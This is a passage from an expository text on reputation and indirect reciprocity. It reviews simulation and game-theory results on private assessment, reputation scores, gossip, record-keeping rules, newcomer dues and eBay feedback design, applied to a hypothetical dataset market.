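The theory behind the leading eight assumes public assessment, in which everyone holds the same opinion of each player, even when that opinion is wrong. In Pacheco and colleagues' model, one witness judges each action and the whole tribe adopts the verdict. Suppose the witness wrongly gives Dan a bad reputation. Eve refuses to help him, and whoever judges Eve also believes that Dan is bad, so she keeps her good reputation and the error doesn't spread. If observers formed their own opinions, Eve might refuse Dan in front of someone who still thought well of him and would see her justified refusal as defection.

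## What happens when observers disagree about who is good?

Under private assessment, each agent keeps its own list of who is good or bad and updates the list from what it sees. A single mistake can then set off a series of disagreements, even among agents who follow the same norm.

### One misperception among four players

Suppose Dan, Eve, Finn and Gail all follow stern judging and think well of one another. Dan helps Finn, but Eve misreads this as a refusal and decides that Dan is bad. Nobody makes another mistake. The table shows one possible series of meetings.

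| Meeting | What Eve concludes | What the other three conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Eve refuses Dan | She was right to refuse a bad player | Eve refused a good player, so she is bad |
| Finn refuses Eve | Finn refused a good player, so he is bad | Finn was right to refuse a bad player |
| Gail helps Dan | Gail helped a bad player, so she is bad | Gail helped a good player, so she is good |

Eve now thinks everyone else is bad, and everyone else thinks she is bad. Nothing they do later can change this. When Finn helps Gail, Eve sees one bad player helping another, which stern judging condemns. When Eve refuses Gail, the others see her refuse a good player, which stern judging also condemns.

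Under simple standing, the first two meetings go the same way, but Eve still considers Gail good because helping a bad player doesn't hurt a donor's reputation. Eve also forgives Dan and Finn the next time each helps someone, and the others forgive Eve once she helps Gail.

### The leading eight under private assessment

In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) simulated all eight norms under these conditions. In each round, a random donor helps or refuses a random recipient. Those two always learn what the donor did, and every other player has a 90 per cent chance of seeing it. Anyone who learns of the action misreads it 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and then updates only their own opinion of the donor.

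They first kept strategies fixed in a population of 90, split equally among followers of one of the norms, unconditional helpers and defectors. After two million rounds, they compared how the norm's followers rated each group. They then let strategies evolve in a population of 50, with b = 5 and c = 1. Players could follow the norm, help unconditionally or defect. They tended to copy others who earned more, and rarely tried a strategy at random.

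| Norm | Followers rate each other good | Followers rate defectors good | Time the norm prevails | Time defection prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | 88% | 8% | 30% | 66% |
| L2, consistent standing | 57% | 10% | 89% | 11% |
| L3, simple standing | 90% | 31% | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| L4 | 87% | 31% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| L5 | 65% | 42% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| L6, stern judging | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
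| L7, staying | 86% | 5% | 24% | 70% |
| L8, judging | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

L3 to L6 fail because, as described earlier, defectors gain good reputations by refusing to help one another. Once everyone defects, these norms have almost no chance of spreading again. L8 survives half the time only because its followers think everyone is bad and so behave exactly like defectors.

L1 and L7 go through the same cycle that Nowak and Sigmund found with image scoring. Unconditional helpers can replace the norm's followers because they never refuse to help someone whom others rate good. Followers of L1 rate unconditional helpers good 97 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for one another.

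L2 resists both rivals, but its followers think well of each other only a little over half the time, and cooperation rarely exceeds 65 per cent. Its 89 per cent share also depends on having only two rivals. Hilbe and colleagues found that another variant can invade L2 when b is between about 1.5 and 5 times c. This variant differs only in that it condemns good donors who refuse to help a bad player.

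*The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* (Perret, Krellner and Han, 2021) simulates competition between assessment rules under private assessment. The successful cooperative rules all approved of a good donor who helped a bad player, because otherwise cooperators lose their good reputations whenever observers disagree about the recipient. Only half of the leading eight rules (L1, L3, L4 and L7) approve of such help. L2 does not, which helps explain why it survives in the simulations without producing much cooperation.

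### Why strict norms suffer most

Hilbe and colleagues also calculated what happens after a single disagreement if everyone sees every action and nobody errs again. Under L1, L2, L3 and L5, the population always returns to full agreement. Under L4 and L7, it almost always does. Under stern judging and judging, the player who started the disagreement has a 1/N chance of ending up permanently at odds with everyone else, or 2 per cent in a group of 50. When a group of that size does recover under these two norms, it takes about 175 rounds on average, compared with 49 to 57 under L1.

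The 98 per cent chance of recovery offers little reassurance because the population rarely goes 175 rounds without new errors. At the error and observation rates in the simulations, about two of the 50 players misread any given action, so new disagreements appear long before the old ones are resolved.

A short calculation shows where this leads under stern judging. An observer approves of a donor exactly when the two agree about the recipient, since the donor then either helps someone both think good or refuses someone both think bad. Let g be the share of opinions that are good. If opinions are independent, two players agree about a third with probability g² + (1 − g)². With a chance ε of misreading the action, g must satisfy

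g = (1 − ε)(g² + (1 − g)²) + 2εg(1 − g).

For any error rate ε above zero and below one half, the only solution is g = 1/2, so even rare errors eventually leave each agent looking good only half the time. This is also true of a defector, which therefore receives as much help as anyone else without giving any. Under simple standing, the same reasoning with a 5 per cent error rate implies that followers look good about 83 per cent of the time and a lone defector about 21 per cent.

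The rule that observers approve of those who agree with them also explains how hostile camps can form. If a population splits into two camps that each think well only of their own members, people in the same camp agree about everyone and keep approving of each other. They disagree with the other camp about everyone, so each camp sees the other's loyalty as misconduct.

Le and Baek (2025) note in *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* that the judging norm can produce more than two camps. Suppose there are three camps, and a member of the second refuses to help a member of the third. An observer in the first camp thinks both are bad. Under stern judging, the observer would rate the donor as good for refusing, which would begin to mend relations between the first two camps, but under judging the observer still rates the donor as bad.

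### When some observers are more careless than others

In the models discussed so far, all players are equally likely to err. Le and Baek gave each of 100 players a different chance, from 0 to one half, of recording the opposite of the correct assessment. They asked whether players who erred more often earned less.

In the approximation for simple standing, an observer with error rate σ has a good opinion of a share (3 − 2σ)/4 of the others. That share is 75 per cent for an observer who makes no errors and 50 per cent for one who guesses at random. Careless players therefore help less often and give up less of their own payoff, while others treat them much the same as anyone else.

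The judging norm penalises careless players most clearly. A perfectly careful observer comes to think that nobody is good, whereas a random guesser still thinks well of half the population and keeps helping people who give little back. Le and Baek suggest that this could give judging a selective advantage. But the penalty arises in a society where cooperation has largely broken down, so it is a poor reason to choose judging for a market. Under stern judging, carelessness makes no difference because everyone's opinions are already random.

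### Forgiving at random

Generosity helps simpler forms of reciprocity survive errors. Two players who copy each other's last move can stop retaliating if they occasionally forgive a defection. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, tested two versions of generosity with the leading eight. Under assessment generosity, an observer sometimes records a good opinion when the norm calls for a bad one. Under action generosity, a donor sometimes helps when the norm calls for refusal.

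Assessment generosity made matters worse in a repeat of Hilbe and colleagues' simulation of L1, in which observers forgave 5 per cent of bad judgements. Followers of L1 rated each other bad 12.5 per cent of the time, up from 11.6 per cent, and rated defectors good 13.9 per cent of the time, up from 7.5 per cent. When strategies evolved, the time spent in defection rose from 65.8 to 78.6 per cent.

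Private forgiveness creates new disagreements. If Eve forgives a cheat, she will help him and think badly of Finn for refusing to. Finn cannot know that Eve has changed her mind. Action generosity avoids this problem because everyone watching can see the help.

But that help also goes to defectors. Under L1, action generosity slightly increased defection, to 67.0 per cent. It improved results only for L7, whose share rose from 24.3 to 27.4 per cent. The best rate of generosity was about 8 per cent, and even then defection remained the most common outcome. Under norms that condemn helping a bad player, a donor who does so gives up some payoff and also loses reputation.

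### Finer scores

A more successful remedy is to give each observation less weight. In Schmid and colleagues' 2023 paper, every observer keeps a score from −5 to +5 for each player. An action that is good under the norm adds one point, and a bad action subtracts one. When observers apply the norm, they treat anyone with a score of zero or more as good. A single misread action therefore seldom changes whom they help.

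With the same 5 per cent error rate, L1, L2 and L7 each prevailed more than 80 per cent of the time, and L8 almost 70 per cent. Cooperation under the first three was close to 90 per cent, and it stayed above 80 per cent when the error rate doubled. After a single disagreement in a large population, opinions usually recovered before the disagreement led anyone to refuse help.

L3 to L6 still failed, because finer scores do not stop defectors from gaining credit by refusing to help one another. Schmid and colleagues conclude that under private assessment a norm must never reward a bad player for refusing to help another bad player. Only four of the leading eight meet this condition. If the scale is too fine, observers take longer to recognise a defector, and an intermediate number of levels gave the most cooperation. L2 did badly with only three levels, falling from 89 to 46 per cent of the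 time.

Storing eleven levels instead of two takes about three and a half bits per player instead of one, which is trivial for software. The more serious drawback is that, on a tolerant scale, an agent can cheat occasionally and still look good to most observers. Suppose everyone else is honest, and one agent refuses 30 per cent of the good partners it meets. With 5 per cent errors, it appears to help 68 per cent of the time, so its scores drift upwards and it looks good to about 99 per cent of observers. With b = 5 and c = 1, it earns about 4.25 from one turn as donor and one as recipient, while an honest agent earns 4. With only two levels, the occasional cheat would look good 68 per cent of the time and earn 2.7. Schmid and colleagues' simulations included only players who always helped or always refused, so they did not test this kind of cheating.

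People seem to update reputations gradually too. In *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025) showed each participant one of 18 scenarios in which a donor helped or refused to help a recipient. Donor and recipient could each have a good reputation, a bad one or none. The participants' answers fitted a three-level rule in which helping raises the donor's reputation by one level and refusing lowers it by one, except that refusing a bad recipient leaves it unchanged.

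Yamamoto and colleagues then let eight action rules compete under this norm, with b = 3 and c = 1. After a period of widespread defection, the population settled on helping good and neutral players and refusing bad ones, with cooperation close to 100 per cent. Because assessment was public, this result does not show that the rule survives private disagreement. Schmid and colleagues' results for a similar three-level scale are encouraging, since only L2 did worse with three levels than with two.

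The action rules in the competition also depended only on the recipient's reputation. A player that considered its own reputation could refuse to help whenever it was good and help whenever it was neutral. It would never become bad, so it would always receive help while helping only half as often as an honest player. It would earn 5 every two turns instead of 4.

### Bringing opinions back together

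Agents can also compare opinions before they act on them. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) studies a population divided into groups whose members share opinions through gossip. It finds that simple standing supports cooperation however many groups there are, but stern judging no longer does once there are too many.

In one of its examples, b = 2 and c = 1, donors fail to help 2 per cent of the time, and observers make assessment errors at the same rate. If opinions in different groups are independent, the average share of good opinions under stern judging is as follows.

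| Number of equal groups | Good opinions | Can defectors invade? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | No |
| 2 | 83% | No |
| 3 | 71% | No |
| 4 | 64% | Yes |

Defectors can invade when the share falls below about 67 per cent. Stern judging can tolerate more groups if agents trade mostly within their own group, because they then deal mainly with partners who share their opinions.

Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin modelled gossip in 2024. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) uses a version in which a random agent adopts another agent's opinions in each round of gossip. Assessment is private when there is no gossip and public when gossip is unlimited. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) also discusses this model, in which cooperation requires gossip to last longer than a critical duration.

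That duration depends heavily on population size. In the example above, stern judging keeps defectors out if any two agents have at least a 29 per cent chance of having taken their opinion from the same source. Two given agents rarely copy each other in a large population, so reaching 29 per cent takes about 0.17N copies per agent before opinions are next updated, which is about eight in a group of 50 and 170,000 in a population of a million. Sugaya and Wolitzky's blacklists spread much faster because agents merge their lists, whereas here each agent replaces one fallible opinion with another.

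A shared source avoids this problem. If each agent adopts the source's opinion with probability p and otherwise keeps its own, two agents both use the source with probability p². Stern judging then requires p to be about 54 per cent, whether the market has fifty agents or a million. But the source's mistakes reach every agent that consults it, and anyone who controls the source can decide who receives help.

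Gossip can align people's opinions even about actions they have all witnessed. Hilbe and colleagues cite an experiment by Sommerfeld and others in which gossip changed what people believed about such actions, and suggest that norms which fail under private assessment may sustain full cooperation when people share and discuss what they know.

### When a reputation is unknown

Missing some of a player's actions harms cooperation less than not knowing the player's reputation at all. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) finds that seeing fewer actions does not change the conditions for cooperation, because each reputation lasts longer.

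Suppose a population with public assessment sees each action with probability q. Under simple standing, a refusal then gives the donor a bad name with probability only q, but the bad name lasts until the population next sees the donor act, which takes 1/q turns on average. The donor loses b on each of those turns, so the expected loss is q × b/q = b, the same as when every action is seen. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* reaches a similar conclusion for private assessment with continuous scores, where incomplete observation mainly slows the population's approach to its final state.

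Not knowing a partner's reputation is more serious, because a bad reputation then has no consequences for its holder. In *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, Nakamura and Masuda (2011) searched all 512 combinations of 64 assessment rules and eight action rules in which a recipient could be good, bad or unknown. Both donors and observers sometimes did not know the recipient's reputation. The only action rule that sustained cooperation was to help good and unknown players and refuse bad ones.

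Observers also have to judge donors who refuse someone unknown to the observer. Suspicious norms count such a refusal as bad, while trustful norms give the donor the benefit of the doubt. Suppose donors and observers each know a recipient's reputation with probability q, independently of each other, and that errors are rare. Under a suspicious norm, a defector always gets a bad reputation, so cooperation requires q > c/b, as it did under image scoring. Under a trustful norm, the defector escapes blame whenever the observer does not know the recipient, so the condition becomes q² > c/b. In the dataset trade, switching from a suspicious to a trustful norm raises the minimum q from 50 to about 71 per cent.

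But suspicious norms also harm some honest donors. A donor who refuses to help a player it knows to be bad loses its good reputation if the observer does not know why it refused. Under the suspicious version of simple standing, a good reputation is worth qb, and helping the bad player avoids losing it with probability 1 − q. Unconditional helpers can therefore invade if q(1 − q)b > c. This condition is never met in the dataset trade. With b = 5 and c = 1, it is met when q is between about 28 and 72 per cent, although cooperation could otherwise survive with q as low as 20 per cent. Nakamura and Masuda found that trustful norms prevent this invasion and, where they are stable, produce higher payoffs.

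## How little must one know about a partner?

News that passes from partner to partner spreads more slowly in a larger market, so for any given level of patience δ, some markets are too large for it to sustain cooperation. Wolitzky puts the limit at roughly exp(1/(1 − δ)) agents, which is about 22,000 when δ is 0.9. When δ is 0.99, the limit exceeds any conceivable market, but a few committed defectors ruin contagion in much smaller markets, and gossip needs long lists of names. Economists therefore often treat the population as infinite. An agent then never meets anyone connected to somebody it cheated, even through a chain of earlier partners. If partners also change every period, cooperation has to depend on records that a new partner can look up.

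### Three kinds of record

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, classify records by what can change them. A first-order record depends only on the player's own actions. A second-order record also depends on what each partner did, and an interdependent record can depend on the partner's record as well.

| What happened | First-order entry | Second-order entry | Interdependent entry |
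|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Iris and a good partner both cooperate | C | C against C | C against C, partner good |
| 2. Iris and a known cheat both defect | D | D against D | D against D, partner bad |
| 3. Iris cheats a good partner who cooperates | D | D against C | D against C, partner good |
| 4. Iris and a good partner both defect | D | D against D | D against D, partner good |

The last three trades look the same in the first-order record. The second-order record distinguishes trade 3, in which Iris cheated someone honest, from the other two. Only the interdependent record distinguishes trade 2, where Iris had good reason to defect, from trade 4, where she did not.

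Clark and colleagues class the ratings on eBay and Amazon Marketplace as first-order. Airbnb provides some second-order information, because users can look up the feedback that a partner left about others. The leading eight norms need interdependent records, because each judgement depends on the recipient's reputation. Kandori's labels also need them. A player's new label depends only on the two partners' labels and actions in the match, so nobody has to trace a chain of earlier trades, though someone must keep every label up to date.

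### Recording both sides of each trade

Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1995 that labels of this kind can support a wide range of outcomes, including full cooperation, if nobody makes mistakes. Clark and colleagues show that second-order records are enough, even with occasional errors. Their construction for the prisoner's dilemma has two rules.

- Every agent starts out good. It stays good as long as all its trades end in mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and any other outcome makes it bad permanently.
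- Two good agents cooperate with each other. If either agent is bad, both defect.

A bad agent can't regain a good record and expects every partner to defect, so it defects too. A good agent that meets a bad one also expects defection. If it defects, the outcome is D against D and it stays good, whereas if it cooperates, it loses l and its good record.

When two good agents meet, either could gain g by cheating but would lose all its later trade. The condition for deterring this is g ≤ δ/(1 − δ), the same as for two players who meet every period, however large the market.

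Read literally, the first rule also gives the victim of a cheat a bad record, because C against D is not an approved outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, the incentives still work if only D against C gives an agent a bad record.

Errors would eventually give every agent a bad record if nobody ever left the market. This doesn't happen in Clark and colleagues' model because agents have limited lifetimes and newcomers arrive with clean records. Another version of the rule lets a bad agent become good again after M trades that end in mutual defection. When lives are long and errors are rare, M only has to be larger than g, so two such trades would be enough in the dataset market.

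The construction also requires both agents to act before seeing the other's action. If a bad seller could visibly send a proper dataset first, a good buyer would want to pay, because its record would show C against C whoever the seller was. A bad record would then not hurt the seller. Interdependent records solve this problem by penalising a good agent that cooperates with a bad one, as stern judging does.

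### Why a record of one's own actions may not be enough

Let W be the amount by which an agent's future is worth more, in terms of today's payoff, if its record gains a C instead of a D. With first-order records, W cannot depend on what the partner does. For an agent to cooperate with a cooperator, W must be at least g, the gain it gives up. For it to defect on a defector, W must be at most l, since otherwise it would accept the loss to protect its record. Together these require

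g ≤ W ≤ l.

If g exceeds l, no value of W works. If g equals l, the agent must be exactly indifferent, as under image scoring. In a strict equilibrium with g ≥ l, an agent's own record therefore determines whether it cooperates with everyone or with no one. But then no agent responds to its partner's record, so a good record brings no benefit and everyone defects.

Many dilemmas meet the condition that g is below l. When animals mob a predator, for instance, joining in is much more dangerous for an animal whose partner hangs back. Price competition between firms also has g below l, while quantity competition often has g above l. The dataset trade, like every donation game, has g = l, so it does not meet the condition.

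The difficulty disappears if only one side is tempted to cheat. In the product-choice game, a buyer has no reason to take the low-priced version from a diligent seller, so a count of the seller's past failures is enough. Both sides trade on good terms until the count reaches a limit and on bad terms afterwards.

### Takahashi's two equilibria

Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, studied an infinite population in which each player sees everything the current partner has done, but nothing about the partner's partners. The simplest rule is to cooperate only if both records are free of defections. Celiktemur (2011), in *Micro Theory Reading Group*, a set of slides on the paper, gives the range in which this is a strict equilibrium:

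g/(1 + g) < δ < l/(1 + l).

Agents below the lower limit are too impatient to be deterred from cheating. The upper limit exists because refusing to cooperate with a cheat puts a D on the punisher's own record, and a very patient agent would rather be cheated once than lose its clean record. Very patient agents can get around this with Ellison's threads. With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, the range for δ runs from 0.33 to 0.71, and agents with a δ of 0.99 could get into it by splitting play into 34 to 109 threads.

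Takahashi also found an equilibrium that works for any g and l if players are patient enough. Each agent's record determines V, the probability that its next partner cooperates. When the agent defects, V falls by a fraction (1 − δ)g/δ of its current value. When it cooperates, V rises by a fraction (1 − δ)l/δ of the gap between V and 1. In the dataset trade with δ = 0.99, both fractions are about 1 per cent. These changes cancel what the agent expects to gain by defecting, so it is always indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and loses nothing by treating each partner as that partner's record requires.

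As with image scoring, though, indifference is a weak reason to follow the strategy. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, points out that the result fails if looking up a record costs even a tiny amount, because an agent that is indifferent whatever it finds has no reason to look. Awaya restores cooperation by letting players send each other messages.

The equilibrium's response to shocks also depends on g and l. If a small group defects by mistake for a while, cooperation recovers when g is below l and dies out when g is above it. When they are equal, as in the dataset trade, the defection persists but does not spread.

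### Seeing only two past actions

Heller and Mohlin gave agents much less information. Each agent sees a small random sample of its partner's past actions. A few agents are committed to fixed behaviour. The others are extremely patient and, in the main model, base their choice only on the sample.

When g is above l, all the ordinary agents defect. In such games an agent gains less by defecting on a defector than on a cooperator, and a partner with many defections in its sample will probably defect again. A habitual defector would therefore receive more cooperation than an honest agent. If agents can also use their own history or the date, Heller and Mohlin can rule out only full cooperation.

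When g is below l, observing two of a partner's past actions is enough to sustain cooperation. Agents cooperate if they see no defections and defect if they see two. If they see exactly one, some cooperate and others defect, in proportions that keep them indifferent between the two. With only one observed action, cooperation also requires g to be at most 1, because agents have to leave some defections unpunished, which benefits an agent that always defects.

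Heller and Mohlin then varied what agents see of each sampled trade. The table gives the conditions for full cooperation when agents have at least two observations.

| What an agent sees of its partner's past trades | When cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| The partner's own action | g < l |
| Whether both cooperated, but not who was at fault | g < (l + 1)/2 |
| Both sides' actions | g < (l + 1)/2 |
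| The partner's action, but only if the other side cooperated | Always |

More information can therefore prevent cooperation. With g = 2 and l = 2.5, agents can cooperate if they see only their partners' past actions, but not if they see both sides' actions. To deter cheating in this game, later partners who see a defection in the sample of an agent's past play must defect more than half the time. Most defections against cooperators then come from ordinary agents reacting to something in the other side's record, not from committed defectors. An agent that defected against a defector becomes a more worrying partner than one that defected against a cooperator, so agents end up punishing the wrong behaviour.

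The best of the four arrangements leaves out every trade in which the other side defected, so punishing a defector never appears in anyone's sample.

It is less clear whether people use such information well. In *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation*, Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021) report an experiment with real incentives and conclude that showing people their partners' past play may not by itself increase cooperation. They estimate that some participants always defected.

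### Counting defections

In *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, Clark and colleagues study tolerant trigger strategies, which they call GrimK. An agent's record is a count of its apparent defections. Every defection adds one to the count, and cooperation adds one by mistake with a small probability ε. Two agents cooperate if both their counts are below a limit K, and otherwise both defect.

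Under GrimK, counts never fall, so errors would eventually push everyone over the limit if newcomers did not keep entering with a count of zero. As in Fudenberg and Wolitzky's model, agents survive each period with probability γ, so they live 1/(1 − γ) periods on average. The survival probability also serves as the discount factor, because an agent weights future payoffs by its chance of surviving to receive them.

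Let μ be the share of agents below the limit. When lives are long and errors are rare, two temptations determine how large μ can be.

The first is a newcomer's temptation to cheat a cooperator. Cheating gains the newcomer g but uses up one of its K allowed defections. An agent's count normally rises when it meets a partner over the limit, which happens once every 1/(1 − μ) periods. Losing one allowed defection therefore takes away that many periods of trade, each worth μ on average. But only a share 1 − μ of newcomers live long enough to reach the limit, so the expected loss is μ. Newcomers stay honest if μ is greater than g.

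The second temptation affects an agent with one allowed defection left that meets a partner over the limit. It is supposed to defect, but that would end its own good record. If it cooperates instead, it loses l and can expect μ/(1 − μ) profitable trades before it next meets such a partner. It will defect only if μ/(1 − μ) is less than l, or μ < l/(1 + l). Putting the two together gives

g < μ < l/(1 + l).

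GrimK can sustain cooperation only if g < l/(1 + l), and in the limit of long lives and rare errors the share of cooperators cannot exceed l/(1 + l). With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, the highest share is 2.5/3.5, or about 71 per cent. At that share, both partners are cooperators in only about 51 per cent of trades. A donation game cannot meet the condition, because g = l and l/(1 + l) is always smaller than l.

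The right limit K on recorded defections depends on how long agents live. If they last 100 periods on average and 1 per cent of cooperative acts are recorded as defections, a limit of 37 can hold the share of cooperators at about 71 per cent. The same limit can also hold the share at about 58 per cent, where a market ends up if nearly everyone starts over the limit. When the share is 71 per cent, about 98 per cent of the defections on a cooperator's record come from refusing to cooperate with partners over the limit, as punishment, and only 2 per cent come from errors.

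Slightly shorter lives can raise the maximum share of cooperators, because an agent then gains less by protecting its last allowed defection. Threads have a similar effect, and in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, Clark and colleagues use them to bring the share close to 100 per cent whenever g is below both l and 1. This includes the example with g = 0.5 and l = 2.5. With threads, however, agents have to know when each defection happened as well as how many there were.

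If g is 1 or more, cooperation requires l to be greater than g + g², so l must exceed 6 when g = 2. It also requires agents on their last allowed defection to cooperate with everyone, including defectors, and accept the loss l rather than use that defection. Because these agents stop punishing, their counts rise more slowly and fewer agents end up over the limit. Outside these two cases, the only strict equilibrium is for everyone to defect, provided that matched partners never settle for an outcome when another equilibrium of their match would be better for both.

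Longer lives usually make cheating easier to deter, but only if agents cannot edit their records. Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, finds that very long-lived players who can erase entries almost never cooperate.

### Walking away

First-order records work much better if agents can refuse to trade. Suppose either partner can call off a trade, and both then receive e, a payoff between 0 and 1. An agent with a clean record trades honestly with others that have clean records and refuses to trade with any agent that has ever defected.

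Walking away from an honest partner yields e instead of 1, so nobody is tempted to do it without cause. The record can therefore penalise only defection, which lets agents walk away from a cheat without damaging their own records. Punishment was so difficult before because it damaged the punisher's record. Fudenberg and Wolitzky's "avoided" trades helped contagion in a similar way.

An agent that cheats gains g once and then earns e instead of 1 in every later period, so it is deterred if g ≤ δ(1 − e)/(1 − δ). In the dataset trade with e = 0.25, δ must be at least 0.57. Agents with better outside options have to be more patient.

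Agents that cannot leave can sometimes achieve the same result by visibly giving up money when they defect. If g is below l, an agent can give up an amount between g and l. It is then worse off defecting on a cooperator than cooperating, but still better off defecting on a defector.

Clark and colleagues relate this to a debate about human cooperation. Some researchers argue that self-interest alone cannot explain it, partly because it is hard to tell a deserved punishment from an offence. Nicolas Baumard and Francesco Guala think that people mostly just avoid cheats, and the result for exit supports their view.

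If partners can also choose to stay together, they need no records. Wolitzky describes a rule in which new partners defect on each other for the first T periods and cooperate from then on, and any deviation ends the relationship. They cannot cooperate from the start, because a cheater would leave and exploit someone new. With g = 1 and a survival probability of 0.99, two periods of mutual defection are enough to deter this, and agents still earn about 97 per cent of the full value of honest trade. This rule does not help a buyer that needs only one dataset from each seller.

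### Why a coarse credit record can be better

V. Bhaskar and Caroline Thomas (2018) found another case in which agents do better with less information. In their model, which Wolitzky summarises, a lender decides whether to make a loan, and the borrower then decides whether to repay. Lenders see only the last T periods of a borrower's history and are supposed to refuse anyone who has defaulted in that time.

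Suppose the record covers T = 5 periods and a borrower's only default was five periods ago. The default will drop off the record next period, so this borrower has as much reason to repay as one with a clean history. A lender who can see the date will therefore make the loan. But this shortens the punishment to four periods, which puts borrowers who defaulted four periods ago in the same position. The argument repeats until defaulting goes unpunished and lenders stop lending.

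Lending can survive if the record shows only whether the borrower has defaulted in the last five periods. A lender then can't tell borrowers who are about to regain a clean record from those who defaulted recently and have less to lose by defaulting again, so it refuses them all. Bhaskar and Thomas require an equilibrium to survive small, private differences in players' payoffs, and lending meets this requirement with the coarse record but not with a detailed record of the same periods.

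## What if agents can change names, multiply or file false reports?

A record can deter cheating only if cheaters can't change their names. Under GrimK and most of the other rules described so far, newcomers start with a clean record. A seller in the dataset market could therefore send a junk file, close its account and return under a new name with no defections on its record. Software can do this in seconds, as often as its owner likes.

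### Why newcomers have to pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that when anyone can get a new name for free, no punishment can leave an established player worse off than a newcomer, because the player could escape it by taking a new name. The harshest punishment a community has is therefore to treat a player as a newcomer, which deters nobody if the community treats newcomers well.

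In Friedman and Resnick's model, g = l = 1, as in the dataset trade. Players meet in random pairs, and everyone can look up the full history of every name. After each period, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. If names were permanent, players could sustain almost complete cooperation by defecting only against those who broke the rules in the previous period. When players can change names freely, newcomers instead "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets a veteran, the newcomer cooperates, and the veteran defects with probability d. Veterans cooperate with each other, and so do newcomers.

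Suppose a veteran cheats, gains 1 and takes a new name. With probability 1 − α it is still in the market next period, now as a newcomer. It then meets a veteran with probability 1 − α and, if it has to pay dues, gets −1 instead of 1. That costs it 2(1 − α)d on average. It also loses the chance to collect dues itself, which was worth αd. Adding the two losses and allowing for the chance of leaving, dues deter cheating if

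(1 − α)(2 − α)d ≥ 1.

If agents stay for ten periods on average, α is 0.1 and d must be at least 0.58. A newcomer then earns about −0.05 in its first period, while a veteran earns 1.06 per period. Each payment of dues lowers the newcomer's payoff by 2 and raises the veteran's by only 1, so the average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α).

| Average stay in the market | Chance that a veteran defects on a newcomer | Average payoff |
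|---|---|---|
| 5 periods | 69% | 0.889 |
| 10 periods | 58% | 0.947 |
| 100 periods | 51% | 0.995 |
| 1,000 periods | 50% | 0.9995 |

Over its lifetime, each agent loses about half the value of one honest trade to dues. That loss is small for an agent that trades for years but large for one that its owner starts for a single job. Since d can't exceed 1, the scheme fails if agents stay for fewer than about 2.6 periods on average.

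Most of this loss falls on newcomers who have done nothing wrong, but Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large relative to the error rate, no equilibrium does noticeably better than dues. Imposing dues only after a period in which some veteran misbehaved, for example, would avoid the loss if nobody ever erred, but in a large population somebody errs in almost every period. Having both sides defect when a newcomer meets a veteran would be worse than dues, because the veteran would then gain nothing from the newcomer's loss.

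They point to similar customs online. Some eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, but shipped to established buyers at once. When people traded cards for the game *Magic*, the trader without a reputation had to send first.

### Ratings as retaliation

Permanent names would remove the need for dues, but strangers would still have to rely on what earlier partners reported. Until 2007, eBay buyers and sellers could rate each other positive, neutral or negative. eBay published each rating immediately, so whoever rated second could respond to the first rating.

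*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examines about 700,000 eBay transactions from seven countries. The correlation between the buyer's and seller's ratings was 0.35 when the buyer rated second and 0.88 when the seller did. When both sides left a bad rating, the seller had rated second more than 85 per cent of the time. Sellers who left a negative rating typically did so within a day of receiving a negative one, compared with three days after a positive one.

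Many buyers seem to have kept quiet to avoid this. Two thirds of the users in one of the datasets had no negative ratings, yet Dellarocas and Wood, cited by Bolton and his co-authors, estimated that about 21 per cent of transactions left the buyer at least mildly dissatisfied.

Reciprocity also encouraged satisfied traders to report, because they hoped for a good rating in return. Sellers left a rating 87 per cent of the time if the buyer had already done so and 51 per cent if not. Bolton and colleagues therefore tested two changes that would keep the existing ratings. One hid both ratings until each side had submitted one or the deadline had passed. The other added a second set of ratings that only buyers could give.

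In their laboratory market, three buyers bid for one seller's good, and the seller then saw the price and chose what quality to deliver. Traders achieved 47 per cent of the possible gains under the old rules. Buyer-only ratings raised efficiency by 27 per cent and hidden ratings by 16 per cent, but only the first increase was statistically significant. A feedback score of 10 implied about a 50 per cent chance of high quality under the old rules and an 80 per cent chance under either alternative.

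eBay introduced buyer-only ratings in spring 2007. Sellers saw only averages, so they couldn't tell who had marked them down. In 2008 eBay went further and stopped sellers from giving buyers negative or neutral ratings at all. This suits a market where buyers pay first and sellers have most of the opportunities to cheat. It would suit the dataset trade less well, because a buyer whose payments bounce would never get a bad rating. Hidden ratings would cover both sides, but a cheat could withhold its own rating and keep its victim's complaint out of sight until the deadline.

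Letting traders withdraw ratings can also make ratings less reliable. In Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015), *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, traders in laboratory markets could withdraw negative ratings after settling a dispute. The option was meant to encourage sellers to make amends, but traders distorted their ratings more for strategic reasons, and both trust and honesty declined.

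### Why permanent exclusion can silence victims

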